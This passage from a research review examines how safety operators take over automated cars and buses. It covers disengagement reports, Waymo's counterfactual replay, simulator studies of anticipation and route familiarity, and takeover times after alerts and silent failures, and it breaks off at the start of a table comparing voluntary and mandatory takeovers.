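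The studies counted different records, so these figures do not show a steady trend towards more human takeovers. Boggs and colleagues examined data that included 159,840 disengagements, according to *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, a 2025 paper on an automated shuttle. Zhang and colleagues covered two more years but kept only 14,282 reports. They left out Apple and Uber, whose reports repeated the same information, and any description shorter than five words. One of Uber's entries from 2018 reads, in full, "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion". A description like that might cover many early takeovers, but it does not explain why they happened.

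Of the 7,761 disengagements that drivers started, Zhang and colleagues attribute 1,534 (20%) to the driver, for reasons such as discomfort, and 5,493 (71%) to the automated system. Most of those attributed to the system concern how the vehicle controlled its movements or planned its path. These figures do not clearly support the paper's conclusion that test drivers took over because they were uncomfortable or did not trust the vehicle enough. A driver who distrusts the vehicle because it is about to choose a bad path could fit either category.

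By the 2023 reports, the companies had to state who started each disengagement, but their explanations still gave little detail. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 different descriptions for 6,584 disengagements from that year, an average of 21 disengagements per description. In one example, the driver judged the vehicle to be too close to the edge of the lane, but the company did not specify whether the vehicle was drifting or following a line that the driver disliked. Ward cites researchers who tried to turn earlier reports into test scenarios and often could not reconstruct the situation.

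Many of the takeovers in the 312 descriptions may not have been about stopping. Ward counted "accelerator" 65 times and "brake" 36 times. Companies reuse standard phrases, so these counts don't measure how many takeovers involved each pedal, but they fit reports from operators and Porsche's commuters of cars that were too slow.

### Fewer disengagements may mean more trust

Waymo's reported disengagement rate fell by more than half from 2016 to 2019. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reports 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles in 2016, or one every 5,100 miles. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* reports 110 in 1.45 million miles in 2019, or one every 13,200 miles.

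Better software probably explains part of the fall in the takeover rate, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the rate can also fall because drivers come to trust an unchanged vehicle. The count is too high when operators always override and may be too low when they have stopped worrying. Companies also interpret the reporting rule differently, and the California DMV warns that its reports are not designed for comparing companies.

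Most disengagements are not followed by a crash. Song and colleagues cite two early studies in which 0.5% and 0.8% of disengagements led to one. They also examined reports of 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the automation had been driving. The vehicle disengaged before 24% of these crashes, and in about two-thirds of those cases the collision was the next event. Some of these takeovers probably came too late to help. But crash reports leave out takeovers that prevented a crash, so they cannot show how often takeovers succeed.

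### Reaction times that need an alert

Early reports from California also included reaction times. Under the state's rule, these ran from when the test driver "was alerted of the technology failure" to when the driver assumed manual control, so they don't measure how quickly safety operators take over without an alert. Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times after system failures averaged 0.83 seconds at Google and 0.84 seconds at Mercedes-Benz.

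No alert precedes a pre-emptive takeover or a reactive takeover after a silent failure, so neither has such a starting point. If a bus fails to slow for a van, the California figure of 0.83 seconds leaves out the time the operator takes to notice. Someone who used it for this case would overestimate the distance left for braking.

The reports do not include the useful measurement for an early takeover, which is how long before the expected error the operator acts. This interval could be several seconds, and it depends on what the operator knows rather than on how fast their foot moves.

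### How counterfactual replay works

Counterfactual replay simulates what would have happened without a takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) explains how Waymo runs these simulations.

The simulation starts from the moment of the takeover, with the car's real position, speed and acceleration. Engineers feed the recorded sensor data to the software version the car was running that day, and the software drives a simulated car for the next few seconds. They then check whether the simulated car ever overlaps the recorded position of another road user.

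An overlap does not prove there would have been a crash. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and keeps up the speed. In the replay, the software slows the car, and the vehicle behind, which never had to brake in reality, appears to drive into it.

In such cases, the engineers replace the recorded movement of the other vehicle with a model of how its driver would have responded. The model includes a response time and limits on how hard a person can brake or swerve. If the two vehicles still touch, Waymo counts a simulated contact and uses the speed and angle of impact to estimate its severity.

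### What replay found at Google and Waymo

Google was already using replay for its 2015 report to California, which included 69 disengagements started by its drivers. According to Dixit and colleagues, the simulations showed that 13 of these (19%) would have ended in a collision. The other 56 involved other safety issues, such as perceiving traffic lights properly or yielding to pedestrians.

Waymo's 2020 study covered 6.1 million miles with a trained operator around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles without one in 2019 and 2020. The cars had 20 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and replays of disengagements showed that 27 more would have happened without the takeover. The operator had taken over just before two of the actual contacts, and replay showed that the impact would have been somewhat worse otherwise. Schwall and colleagues therefore counted these two as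 simulated, for a total of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. None of the 47 was expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

Waymo's study included every disengagement, whatever the reason, and more than 99.9% of them led to no simulated contact. In 2015, Google reported a driver's takeover only if safety had required it, so comparing Waymo's result with Google's 19% does not by itself show that operators had become far too cautious.

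If 27 contacts are less than 0.1% of the total, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. In the same year, Waymo reported one every 13,200 miles to California. The roads were different, but most of the gap must come from how a disengagement is defined. Using California's figure as the rate at which Waymo's operators took control would understate that rate by a factor of more than 50.

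Replay counted only contacts, so a takeover made for comfort or traffic flow appears to have prevented nothing. Many disengagements may also have been routine. It would therefore also be a mistake to call 99.9% of the takeovers unnecessary.

The kinds of contact are more informative than the totals:

| Kind of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| At an angle, as when a car turns across another's path | 1 | 14 |
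| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the stationary car | 1 | 2 |

In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. An operator waiting at a red light can do very little to prevent that. Takeovers seem to have made a difference when a vehicle was about to pull out of a side road, which an operator can often see coming. In one case, an articulated lorry failed to stop at a stop sign. In the simulation, the software braked hard, from 44 to 31 mph, but the car still hit the lorry. In the actual drive, the operator avoided the collision.

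These are the clearest cases in any of the logs of operators preventing crashes, but they are not necessarily pre-emptive takeovers. In nearly all of them another road user had broken a rule or driven badly, so the operator may have been reacting to that person rather than anticipating an error by the car. In four more ambiguous cases, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right when another vehicle tried to pass it on the right, and in the replay the Waymo car turned into that vehicle's path. The operators may have expected the car to overlook the other vehicle, or they may have braked because they saw the vehicle coming.

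### The dependence on other road users

The results of a replay depend on how the simulated people behave. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, one 20 metres behind the other, and the front car brakes hard. If the second car brakes equally hard, it loses 15 metres of the gap for every second its driver takes to respond. It stops 2 metres short if the driver responds in 1.2 seconds, but hits the front car if the driver takes 1.5 seconds.

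Waymo's study used models that always give the same response to the same situation. If the modeled driver responds in 1.2 seconds and that is fast enough to avoid contact, the replay shows no collision, even if one real driver in five would have been too slow. A model that drew response times at random would give a 20% chance of a collision. Schwall and colleagues mention this as a possible improvement. They also acknowledge that some simulated collisions would not have happened, and that some harmless replays might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted.

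The one head-on contact depended on an assumption about the other driver. Late at night, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane. In the replay, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, which is a reasonable guess about someone driving on the wrong side of the road. If the driver had swerved, there might have been no contact.

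Waymo also built the models, ran the simulations and published the results. The models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the cases with slower or less careful drivers. Real crash records can answer part of the question directly for cars that now carry passengers without an operator, but not for prototypes that still need one.

Wang and Zhou's more recent calculation of excess looming resembles counterfactual replay, but it simulates a human driver while the automation is in control, instead of simulating the automation after a human has taken over. Because the simulation runs for only one second and uses the recorded movement of the vehicle ahead, it needs no assumptions about how anyone else would respond. When Wang and Zhou replaced the recorded movement with several kinds of prediction, the gain in predicting takeovers was similar. But the method only compares two ways of driving,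 and cannot show whether the automation would have crashed.

Replay is also least reliable for the earliest takeovers. If an operator brakes two seconds before a roadworks sign, a simulation of a few seconds can show whether the bus would have braked harshly. If the operator takes over a minute before a difficult junction, the bus might have arrived earlier or later without the takeover and met different traffic, which the simulation would have to generate instead of replaying. For a takeover that early, letting the bus drive itself through the junction on other trips, where that is safe, would be more informative.

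## Experiments on anticipation and familiar routes

In a simulator, unlike on the road, researchers can stage the same foreseeable event for every driver and see who acts before it happens. They can also have people drive a road until they know it well, then surprise them. The results of these two kinds of experiment seem inconsistent about whether experience helps. Experienced drivers anticipate more conflicts than novices do, but people who know a road respond more slowly to surprises on it.

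### Recognising a conflict before it starts

Stahl (2015), in *Defining, Investigating and Supporting Anticipatory Driving*, describes anticipation as recognising a common type of traffic situation from its cues and positioning the vehicle for what will probably happen next. For example, when a car in the right-hand lane of an American motorway is catching up with a slow lorry, its driver will soon have to brake or pull out. A driver approaching in the left lane who notices the shrinking gap can ease off several seconds before the car indicates.

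Stahl ran two experiments on manual driving at the University of Toronto under the supervision of Donmez and Jamieson. Each scenario contained a conflict with a clear beginning, such as the moment when the car ahead braked. Stahl counted anything the driver did about the conflict before that moment as a pre-event action. In the first experiment, experienced drivers acted early more often than novices. They often explained their early actions afterwards by referring to similar situations they had met before.

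The second experiment had 48 participants. Half were novices who had held a licence for three years or less, and the other half had at least eight years' experience and had driven more than 20,000 km in the past year. They encountered the slow lorry, a line of cars braking behind a tractor, and a lorry stranded at the roadside. Before Stahl introduced any displays to help them, the experienced drivers' odds of acting early were 10.8 times those of the novices. At that ratio, if 10% of novices reached a given number of early actions, about 55% of experienced drivers would.

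Driving experience may not explain all of this large difference, because the experienced drivers were also about 20 years older on average. The count also leaves out drivers who saw the conflict coming but chose not to act yet, and Stahl suspected that some of his drivers did this.

### What an operator can learn from a repeated route

An operator who supervises the same bus on the same route every day can learn about the road and its traffic, for instance that parents park in the lane outside a school at half past three. The operator can also learn how the bus behaves there, such as braking late for the parked cars. Practice also makes the takeover smoother, as the operator learns how hard to press the pedal and how far to turn the wheel.

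Of the three kinds of knowledge, only knowing the school traffic would help a driver in an ordinary car. The skill of taking over is the only one that would transfer fully to a different route with the same bus. An operator who takes over early outside the school may be using all three.

Stahl's experiments concern traffic in general rather than any particular road. In the second experiment, each driver met every scenario three times, but Stahl changed the location, surroundings and vehicle colours. Novices who never had a display did no better the second time but had 5.4 times the odds of acting early the third time. They seem to have learned to recognise a type of situation, and an operator could apply that knowledge on a new route.

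### Anticipation with the automation on

*Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles* (He, DeGuzman and Donmez, 2021) reports an experiment with 32 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car that kept its lane and its distance from the car ahead. Half were novices, and half of each group also had a word-search task on a touchscreen, which they could do whenever they liked. Everyone drove through four scenarios, including Stahl's tractor and both of his lorries. The researchers counted early actions, such as braking or lowering the cruising speed, and preparations, such as moving a foot to the brake or holding a finger over the button that switches off the automation.

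Drivers acted early in 25 of the 128 scenarios and prepared without acting in another 13. Eleven of the 32 drivers never did either. The odds of acting or preparing early were 2.9 times as high for experienced drivers as for novices, and about a third as high for drivers with the touchscreen task as for drivers without it. If novices acted or prepared early in 20% of scenarios, experienced drivers would do so in about 42%. The estimate of 2.9 is rough because there were so few drivers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.3.

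When the researchers counted only actions, experience made no significant difference. Experienced drivers seemed to prepare earlier than novices but not to disengage the automation earlier, perhaps because they were waiting to see whether the situation would develop as they expected. There were too few cases to test this. Waiting would have been sensible, since covering the brake has little downside and the automation could handle every event in this experiment. Counting only early takeovers would have left out much of what these drivers did well.

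Among drivers who responded early, distracted drivers were more likely than the others to act rather than just prepare (odds ratio 5.5). They first looked at the cues 2.7 seconds later than the others, so they may not have had time to wait and see. An early takeover can therefore be a sign that the operator noticed the situation late and took over as a precaution.

Experienced drivers spent only slightly more time than novices looking at the cues, and the difference could be due to chance. The explanation suggested by He and colleagues is that experienced drivers were better at interpreting what they saw. Eye tracking alone would therefore not identify the operators who anticipate well. Experienced drivers also reported less trust in everyday machines such as cash dispensers, which may have made them more ready to step in.

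*The Effect of Driving Automation on Drivers' Anticipatory Glances* (He, Kanaan and Donmez, 2021) compared drivers who had automation with drivers in a similar experiment who did not. Automation appeared to let drivers pay more attention to the cues when they had no touchscreen task, but there was no such difference when they had the task.

### Why knowing the system can delay a takeover

People who know where a system reaches its limits can look for the right cues. He and colleagues cite a study in which drivers looked more at the speedometer as they approached the maximum speed of their cruise control. In another, drivers looked more at the road where gaps in the lane markings caused the steering system to fail. These limits resemble an automated bus's recurring behaviors, but they depend on a condition rather than a particular place.

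Knowing how a system usually behaves can also make people wait longer before they intervene. In the earlier example, a bus travels at 10 metres per second towards a stopped van, and an operator who becomes suspicious at 40 metres has 2.75 seconds to act. An operator who knows that the bus normally starts braking at 25 metres has no reason to worry at 40 metres. If the bus then fails to brake at 25 metres, the operator has only 1.25 seconds left to act.

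The operator who knows the bus makes fewer unnecessary takeovers on ordinary days but has less than half as much time to react when the bus fails to respond to the van. This is an expectation mismatch, in which the operator sees the hazard but expects the vehicle to deal with it. Ensuring that operators watch the road will not solve this problem, because the operator in the example was already watching the van. The Milton Park operator who let the bus go up on the kerb was also watching, and expected it to correct itself.

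As operators get to know a vehicle, they may start to judge it by how it normally drives rather than by how they would drive. Wang and Zhou's 2026 analysis of driving logs found some evidence that private motorists compare the automation with their own driving, but it did not track whether that standard changed over time.

An older simulator study by Merat and Jamson, described by He and colleagues, suggests that people wait longer to brake when the car is driving itself. When a traffic light ahead changed from amber to red, people driving by hand braked before the car in front did, while people in automated cars braked only after it had.

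Alerts can encourage people to wait even longer. For *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* (2021), He, Kanaan and Donmez tested 48 drivers, half of them novices, in another simulated Level 2 car. Everyone had the touchscreen task and went through eight scenarios. In four of them, the car would crash unless the driver intervened. One group had a basic display that showed whether the automation was on. A second group had alerts that told them to take over and a display of how well the automation could cope. A third group had both of these and a diagram of the surrounding traffic.

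The 16 drivers who had alerts but no traffic diagram took no early action in any of 128 scenarios. Some of them prepared to intervene but then waited for the alert. The researchers think these drivers may have recognised the conflict but relied on the system to tell them when to act. Others may not have recognised it, since this group looked at the cues later and for less time than the other groups.

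In the scenarios where they had to intervene, these drivers still kept a larger minimum gap to the vehicle ahead than drivers with the basic display, and they trusted the automation more. However, every alert in the experiment was correct, and a driver who has learned to wait for alerts will be unprepared when the automation fails without one. A developer would not detect this problem from the drivers' satisfaction or their performance with working alerts.

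Experience had no significant effect on anticipation in this experiment. The displays may have mattered more than experience, or the effect in the 32-driver study may have been partly due to chance. *Understanding and Supporting Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles*, a summary of He's doctoral thesis from the University of Toronto's UTTRI, concludes that how much drivers rely on the automation may affect anticipation more than how much they look at the cues.

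### How familiar roads reduce attention

In his master's thesis, *Route Familiarity Breeds Inattention and Cell-Phone Adds to it* (2009), Yanko trained one group of drivers on Route A in a simulator and another on Route B, then tested both on Route A. Everyone had practised in the simulator, so the groups differed mainly in whether they knew the road. The drivers who knew the route were slower to brake when a car pulled out or people ran into the road.

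Yanko and Spalek (2013), in *Route familiarity breeds inattention*, ran three experiments in which people followed another car and pressed a button when they noticed a pedestrian heading for the road. Drivers who knew the route followed more closely and were slower to notice pedestrians. Following closely might itself have slowed them, because someone close behind another car has to watch it carefully. In the second experiment, the researchers kept the following distance constant, and drivers who knew the route were still slower to respond both to the car ahead and to pedestrians. In the third, they made drivers concentrate on driving, and the effects of familiarity disappeared.

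Yanko and Spalek attribute the slower responses to mind-wandering, which they link to the lower effort of driving a familiar road. Yanko's doctoral thesis, *The effects of route-familiarity and mind wandering on driving behaviour*, reports that mind-wandering on its own impairs driving in much the same way. He also argues that people's minds wander less when they know somebody is monitoring them. If so, familiarity may impair an operator less when an engineer is sitting behind them than when they work alone.

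These experiments could detect the harms of familiarity with a route but not its possible benefits, because the car ahead braked at random places and knowing the road did not help anyone predict when it would brake. On a real bus route, some hazards occur in the same place every day, so familiarity might help an operator anticipate them.

Charlton and Starkey found both good and bad effects of practice. In *Driving on familiar roads* (2013), they paid people to drive the same simulated road in 20 sessions over three months, and compared these drivers with a group who drove the same scenarios in a single session. The Association for Psychological Science's *Navigating Familiar Roads May Lead to Driving on “Autopilot”* gives the number of practised drivers as 24, although Charlton and Starkey's earlier conference paper, *Does Familiarity breed inattention?* (2012), mentions 29 participants.

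The practised drivers found driving less and less demanding and noticed less around them. The Association for Psychological Science reports that by the seventh drive they were less likely to notice when a building had disappeared or a traffic sign had changed. But they became better at detecting missing lane lines and at spotting a type of vehicle the researchers had asked them to look for.

Psychologists explain this pattern by distinguishing controlled from automatic processing. In Schneider and Shiffrin's 1977 theory, as Yanko summarises it, controlled processing adapts well to change but takes a lot of attention. Automatic processing is fast and takes little attention, but works well only while the task stays the same. A driver who has followed the same lane lines for weeks soon notices when one is missing because steering depends on it, whereas the missing building doesn't affect steering.

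Moving a foot to the pedal before a troublesome roadworks sign could become automatic for an operator in the same way, which would make the takeover faster and leave more attention for other things. But the operator might be concentrating on the sign when a child runs out 50 metres before it. Someone who already knows what is on the road signs can ignore most of them without harm, but might then miss a new one put up by contractors.

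None of the participants in these familiarity experiments was supervising automation, which could improve or worsen attention on a familiar route. An operator does not have to steer and so can spend more time looking around. But steering by the lane lines gives a driver a constant reason to look at them, and an operator whose hands are off the wheel may lose that benefit of practice while still becoming inattentive through familiarity.

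### Displays and training that support anticipation

The traffic diagram in the 48-driver experiment made drivers more likely to anticipate. Drivers with the diagram had 2.6 times the odds of acting or preparing early as drivers with the basic display, and almost ten times the odds of drivers with alerts but no diagram. Drivers with the diagram also kept the largest minimum gaps in the scenarios where they had to intervene.

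The diagram showed the relevant vehicles, where they might go and where conflicts might arise. The simulator supplied this information without errors. In a real vehicle, the information would have to come from sensors or from radio messages sent by other vehicles and roadside equipment. The diagram could therefore leave out whatever the sensors missed, as could the screen in the Linköping shuttles.

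Stahl had tested simpler displays for manual driving. One pointed out the most important cue, such as a tractor. The other also showed what might happen next, such as cars braking behind the tractor. Novices' odds of acting early increased about 20-fold with the first display and 10-fold with the second, which brought them roughly level with experienced drivers. But only eight novices used each display, and neither improvement was quite statistically significant compared with the change among novices who had no display.

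He and colleagues raise another doubt about these results. Stahl's displays appeared when the cues became visible, so drivers may have responded to the display appearing without understanding the traffic. The diagram that He and colleagues used was on throughout the drive, which makes this explanation less likely for their own results.

The improvement in Stahl's experiment did not last. When he switched the displays off, both groups of novices who had used them acted early less often, while novices who had never had a display improved. People who rely on a display may get less practice at finding the cues themselves, so operators who will sometimes have to work without a display should do some of their training without it.

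Stahl cites a 2007 study by Fisher and colleagues in which drivers trained to recognise risks later looked at the risky parts of a scene more often than untrained drivers did, both in a simulator and on the road. This kind of training could teach an operator to watch the gap between a parked van and the kerb for pedestrians. Operators also need examples of the vehicle's own errors to learn, for instance, that a particular bus brakes late for vans.

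### How to isolate route knowledge

The experiments differ in which kinds of knowledge they vary:

| Study | Road and traffic | Vehicle's habits | Taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl, second experiment | Years of driving; same scenarios in new places | No automation | No automation |
| He and colleagues, 32 drivers | Years of driving | Same for everyone | Same basic training |
| He and colleagues, 48 drivers | Years of driving | Same automation, different displays | Same basic training, but only some had alerts |
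| Yanko and Spalek | Known or unknown route | No automation | No automation |
| Charlton and Starkey | 20 sessions or one | No automation | No automation |

Neither these experiments nor the interviews, ride-along observations and logs from real services measured how early trained operators take over on familiar and unfamiliar routes with the same software. The two experiments on early action with automation used members of the public, most of whom had never used such a system, and each drive lasted only about five or six minutes. Neither experiment included an error that recurred at the same place.

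Researchers could adapt Yanko's two-route design to fill this gap. They would give all operators the same basic takeover training, then have some supervise a simulated bus on Route A for several weeks, some drive Route A by hand, and some supervise the bus on Route B. Everyone would then supervise the bus on Route A with the same software. The software would brake harshly at one roadworks sign, as it had during the training, and make a new error somewhere else.

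Only operators who had supervised the bus on Route A would know what it does at the sign. Those who had driven Route A by hand would not know the bus, and the Route B group would not know the road. The researchers could measure how long before the sign each operator took over, how quickly they responded to the new error, and how often they took over when the bus would have driven normally. If place-specific knowledge works as the Milton Park operators described, those who had supervised on Route A should take over earliest at the sign. If the familiarity experiments also apply to supervision, they might be slower than the Route B group to catch the new error.

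## Experiments on response time and long monitoring

In most takeover experiments, the participant reads or plays a game in a simulated Level 3 car until an alarm sounds, and the researchers time how long the person takes to start driving. A safety operator who takes over early has heard no alarm, so these results apply only indirectly. Experiments on errors without an alert, and on takeovers that drivers make by choice, are closer to the operator's job, but there are fewer of them.

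### Takeover time after an alert

The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the start of manual driving. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found that researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some say it starts when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues say it starts at the first conscious input, usually when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%. If a driver grips the wheel one second after the request and steers after three, the takeover time is one second by the first definition and three by the second.

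The review draws on a 2019 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Zhang, who is not the Zhang who analysed California's disengagement reports. Across the 520 takeover cases it covered, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds.

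Liang and colleagues attribute this gap to the difference between real cars and simulators, but it could also reflect a difference between people. The lowest of the four manufacturers' averages, 0.83 seconds, matches the figure Google reported to California, so these cases probably involve professional test drivers who were already watching the road. Many simulator participants were on the phone or watching a video.

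Takeover time also depends on how early the alert comes and how heavy the traffic is. In one experiment in the review, drivers took 2.10 seconds when the alert came 5 seconds before the hazard and 2.89 seconds when it came 7 seconds before. In another, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, while a phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds. A long takeover time can therefore mean that a driver was slow, had no need to hurry, or was checking for a gap in the next lane.

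Takeover times also have a long tail, so a time budget that suits the average driver can be far too short for others. Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton suggesting that this may not be enough for most drivers in real takeovers.

Liang and colleagues recommend adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time, because the driver still has to brake or steer after the first input. Across the studies they compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer, based on the studies' recommended time budgets, was 6 seconds. They also propose that results improve as the time budget grows, then slowly worsen because drivers may mistake a very early alert for a false alarm. They have not yet measured this curve and call for experiments to test it.

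A pre-emptive takeover has no takeover time in this sense, because there is no alert to measure from. The time remaining when the operator acts is a measure that works for every kind of takeover. Suppose a steering error would put a car off the road 2 seconds after the error begins. A driver who responds 1.2 seconds into the error has 0.8 seconds left. A driver who takes over 3 seconds before the error would have begun has 5 seconds left.

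### Why a fast takeover is not always a good one

Suppose two operators are each travelling at 10 metres per second when a stopped van comes into view 40 metres ahead. The first responds in 0.8 seconds, brakes at 7 metres per second squared and stops 25 metres short of the van. The second responds in 1.5 seconds, brakes at 3 metres per second squared and stops 8 metres short. The first operator's harder braking may have thrown a standing passenger to the floor or surprised the driver behind. The second takeover was better, provided that nothing came out from behind the van.

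Researchers have no agreed way to score such differences. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, including sideways acceleration, heart rate and the driver's own satisfaction. Several studies use a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, but drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, according to a 2018 paper cited in the review.

The thresholds can also be unsuitable for buses. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) mentions one study that rated a takeover as unsatisfactory if the combined forward and sideways acceleration exceeded 11 metres per second squared, which is more than the acceleration of a falling object. By this standard, both operators in the example did well.

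Awareness of the surrounding traffic is harder to measure, because a driver can swerve neatly around a van without having checked for a motorcycle alongside. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better awareness of the situation were faster to make immediate responses to an alert, such as looking up and pressing the switch. Once the researchers had allowed for drivers' spare mental capacity, awareness added little to the prediction of how soon they began to drive consciously. An operator who is watching the road but also dealing with a passenger's question might touch the brake promptly and still be slow to work out what to do next.

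### Steering failures without a warning

Silent failures are a better model of the operator's task, because the person has to notice the error. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) varied the severity of such failures more systematically than earlier researchers had. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car as it drove round a bend at 8 metres per second (18 mph). A few seconds into each 15-second trial, the car began to steer slightly wrong. Without a takeover, it would have left the road between 2.2 and 19.5 seconds later. Participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and pulled a paddle behind it to take over.

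The time they had left when they took over rose steadily with the time available. The line that Mole and colleagues fitted to the results gives these averages for the four failures that each participant met repeatedly:

| Time until the car would leave the road | Average response time | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
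| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

The same people took 1.1 seconds to respond in one case and 5.8 seconds in another, and they were safer in the second. A gentle drift is harder to notice but less urgent, so ranking these takeovers by response time alone would put them in the wrong order.

The car left the road in only nine trials (0.25%). In all nine, the driver had already taken over but could not turn the car in time. These trials would all count as successes in a log that recorded only whether the driver took over before the car left the road.

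In half of the trials, participants also had to listen for certain letters and count them. This made them respond about 0.2 seconds later on average. It also weakened their steering by about 12% compared with takeovers without the counting task that had the same amount of time left. Participants didn't have to look away to do the task, so an operator's conversation with a passenger or a control room might have a similar effect.

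Mole and colleagues found that differences between one person's responses accounted for about 61% of the variability, and differences between people's averages for 35%. If safety operators vary in the same way, hiring those with the fastest average responses would help less than it seems, because they would still sometimes respond slowly.

For a failure that leaves the driver 2 seconds to act, Mole and colleagues' model predicts that the driver will act too late in 1.3% of cases, or 4.4% with the letter-counting task. These figures are optimistic because the participants faced no traffic and knew that failures were coming. Citing the 2019 meta-analysis, Mole and colleagues note that drivers who do not expect a takeover are about a second slower. With that extra second of delay, the model predicts that the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures on two typical British bends.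 One is a rural bend at 60 mph, where a car that stopped turning would be out of its lane in 1.6 seconds, and the other is a motorway bend, where it would take 2.7 seconds.

An actual experiment produced a similar percentage. *Effect on Mode Awareness When Changing from Conditionally to Partially Automated Driving* (Feldhütter, Härtwig and colleagues, 2019) put 45 people in a simulator that alternated between Level 3, where they could look away, and Level 2, where they had to supervise. When the automation switched itself off without warning, 75% of participants could not prevent the car from leaving its lane, according to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021).

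Feldhütter and colleagues concluded that drivers paid less attention at Level 2 because the system had been very reliable and they had come to depend on it. The researchers had instead expected people to confuse the two levels. Their result depends on how quickly the car drifted out of its lane, so it is not a general failure rate. Mole and colleagues' participants almost always coped with 2.2 seconds, but they were waiting for something to go wrong.

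Other experiments fall between these two. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) exposed 30 drivers to six silent failures in each condition. The drivers eventually noticed every failure, but left their lane more often when they had a visual task. Mole and colleagues add that these drivers responded more slowly on straight roads than on bends, where the error was more urgent. *Analysis of drivers' reaction to automation failures in a curve scenario*, a student thesis, divided 18 drivers in a moving simulator into a faster and a slower group. The slower group took an average of 2.97 seconds to respond. In Mole and colleagues' most severe failure, the car would have been off the road by then.

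### Failures to brake, and results from a test track

Failures in following another vehicle more closely resemble the earlier example of the bus and the van. In *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022), each simulator trial ended with the automation losing track of the car ahead and pressing the accelerator. With full automation, 5 of the 24 participants crashed into the car ahead.

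The same people also drove with a system that shared control by pushing the pedal back against their foot. When that system failed in the same way, the gap never came close to zero. These drivers were still operating the pedal, so they did not have to take back control. A safety operator who covers the brake is less involved than they were, but still saves the time needed to move a foot to the pedal.

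In *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019) studied how drivers respond when cruise control that normally keeps its distance fails to brake for the car ahead. Drivers braked later than they did when controlling the distance themselves. The researchers tested two explanations. The first is that drivers expect the system to brake, so they disregard the growing image of the car ahead as long as it matches that expectation. A familiar vehicle can cause this kind of expectation mismatch. The second is that automation makes drivers less alert, so they take in the same evidence more slowly. According to Mole and colleagues, models based on either explanation reproduced the delays.

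The difference is important because it determines the remedy. An operator who wrongly expects the bus to brake needs to know about the cases where it doesn't, whereas one who has become less alert needs a break or something to do.

Tests with real cars also suggest that watching the road is not enough to make taking over easy. TU Dresden (2022) and the German vehicle-testing company DEKRA staged four test-track scenarios in which people had to take over without a prompt from the car. DEKRA's *Automated driving* reports that this was sometimes very difficult even for people with no other task. According to the press release, published by the German science news service idw, fewer than 10% of earlier papers dealt with failures that come without a prompt.

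Researchers have since given silent failures more attention. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a paper on displays for Level 2 cars, still finds that most design studies concern alerts, but it cites one study in which projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen improved responses to silent failures. Such a display would help an operator if the bus's planned path ran through a space occupied by a van, but not if the path was right and the steering failed to follow it.

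These experiments provide little evidence about early takeovers, partly because of how researchers handle them. Mole and colleagues removed the 2.5% of trials in which the participant took control before the failure began. That was reasonable for a study of responses to failures, but some of those participants may have been anticipating trouble, and their trials would be among the most interesting in a study of safety operators.

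### Mandatory and voluntary takeovers

Ansar and Farooq compared takeovers that the system demanded with takeovers that drivers chose to make. Their 104 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and made 304 takeovers in simulated Level 3 cars. The weather, light and traffic varied, and half the time participants had another task to do. In a mandatory takeover, the car might prompt the driver to steer around a broken-down vehicle. In a voluntary one, drivers took control when they liked, for comfort or because they preferred to drive.

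The researchers measured reaction time only for the mandatory takeovers, since the voluntary ones had no alert to measure from. It averaged 2.63 seconds. Because the participants knew what was coming, Ansar and Farooq multiplied this average by 1.35, a correction factor from earlier work, to estimate a reaction time of 3.55 seconds for a surprised driver.

The comparison of the two kinds of takeover covers how the car moved in the 4 seconds after the driver took control. The table shows averages for each participant's first takeover in a scenario. The standard deviation, in brackets, measures how much the takeovers varied. Jerk is how quickly acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt.

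| In the 4 seconds after takeover | Voluntary | Mandatory |
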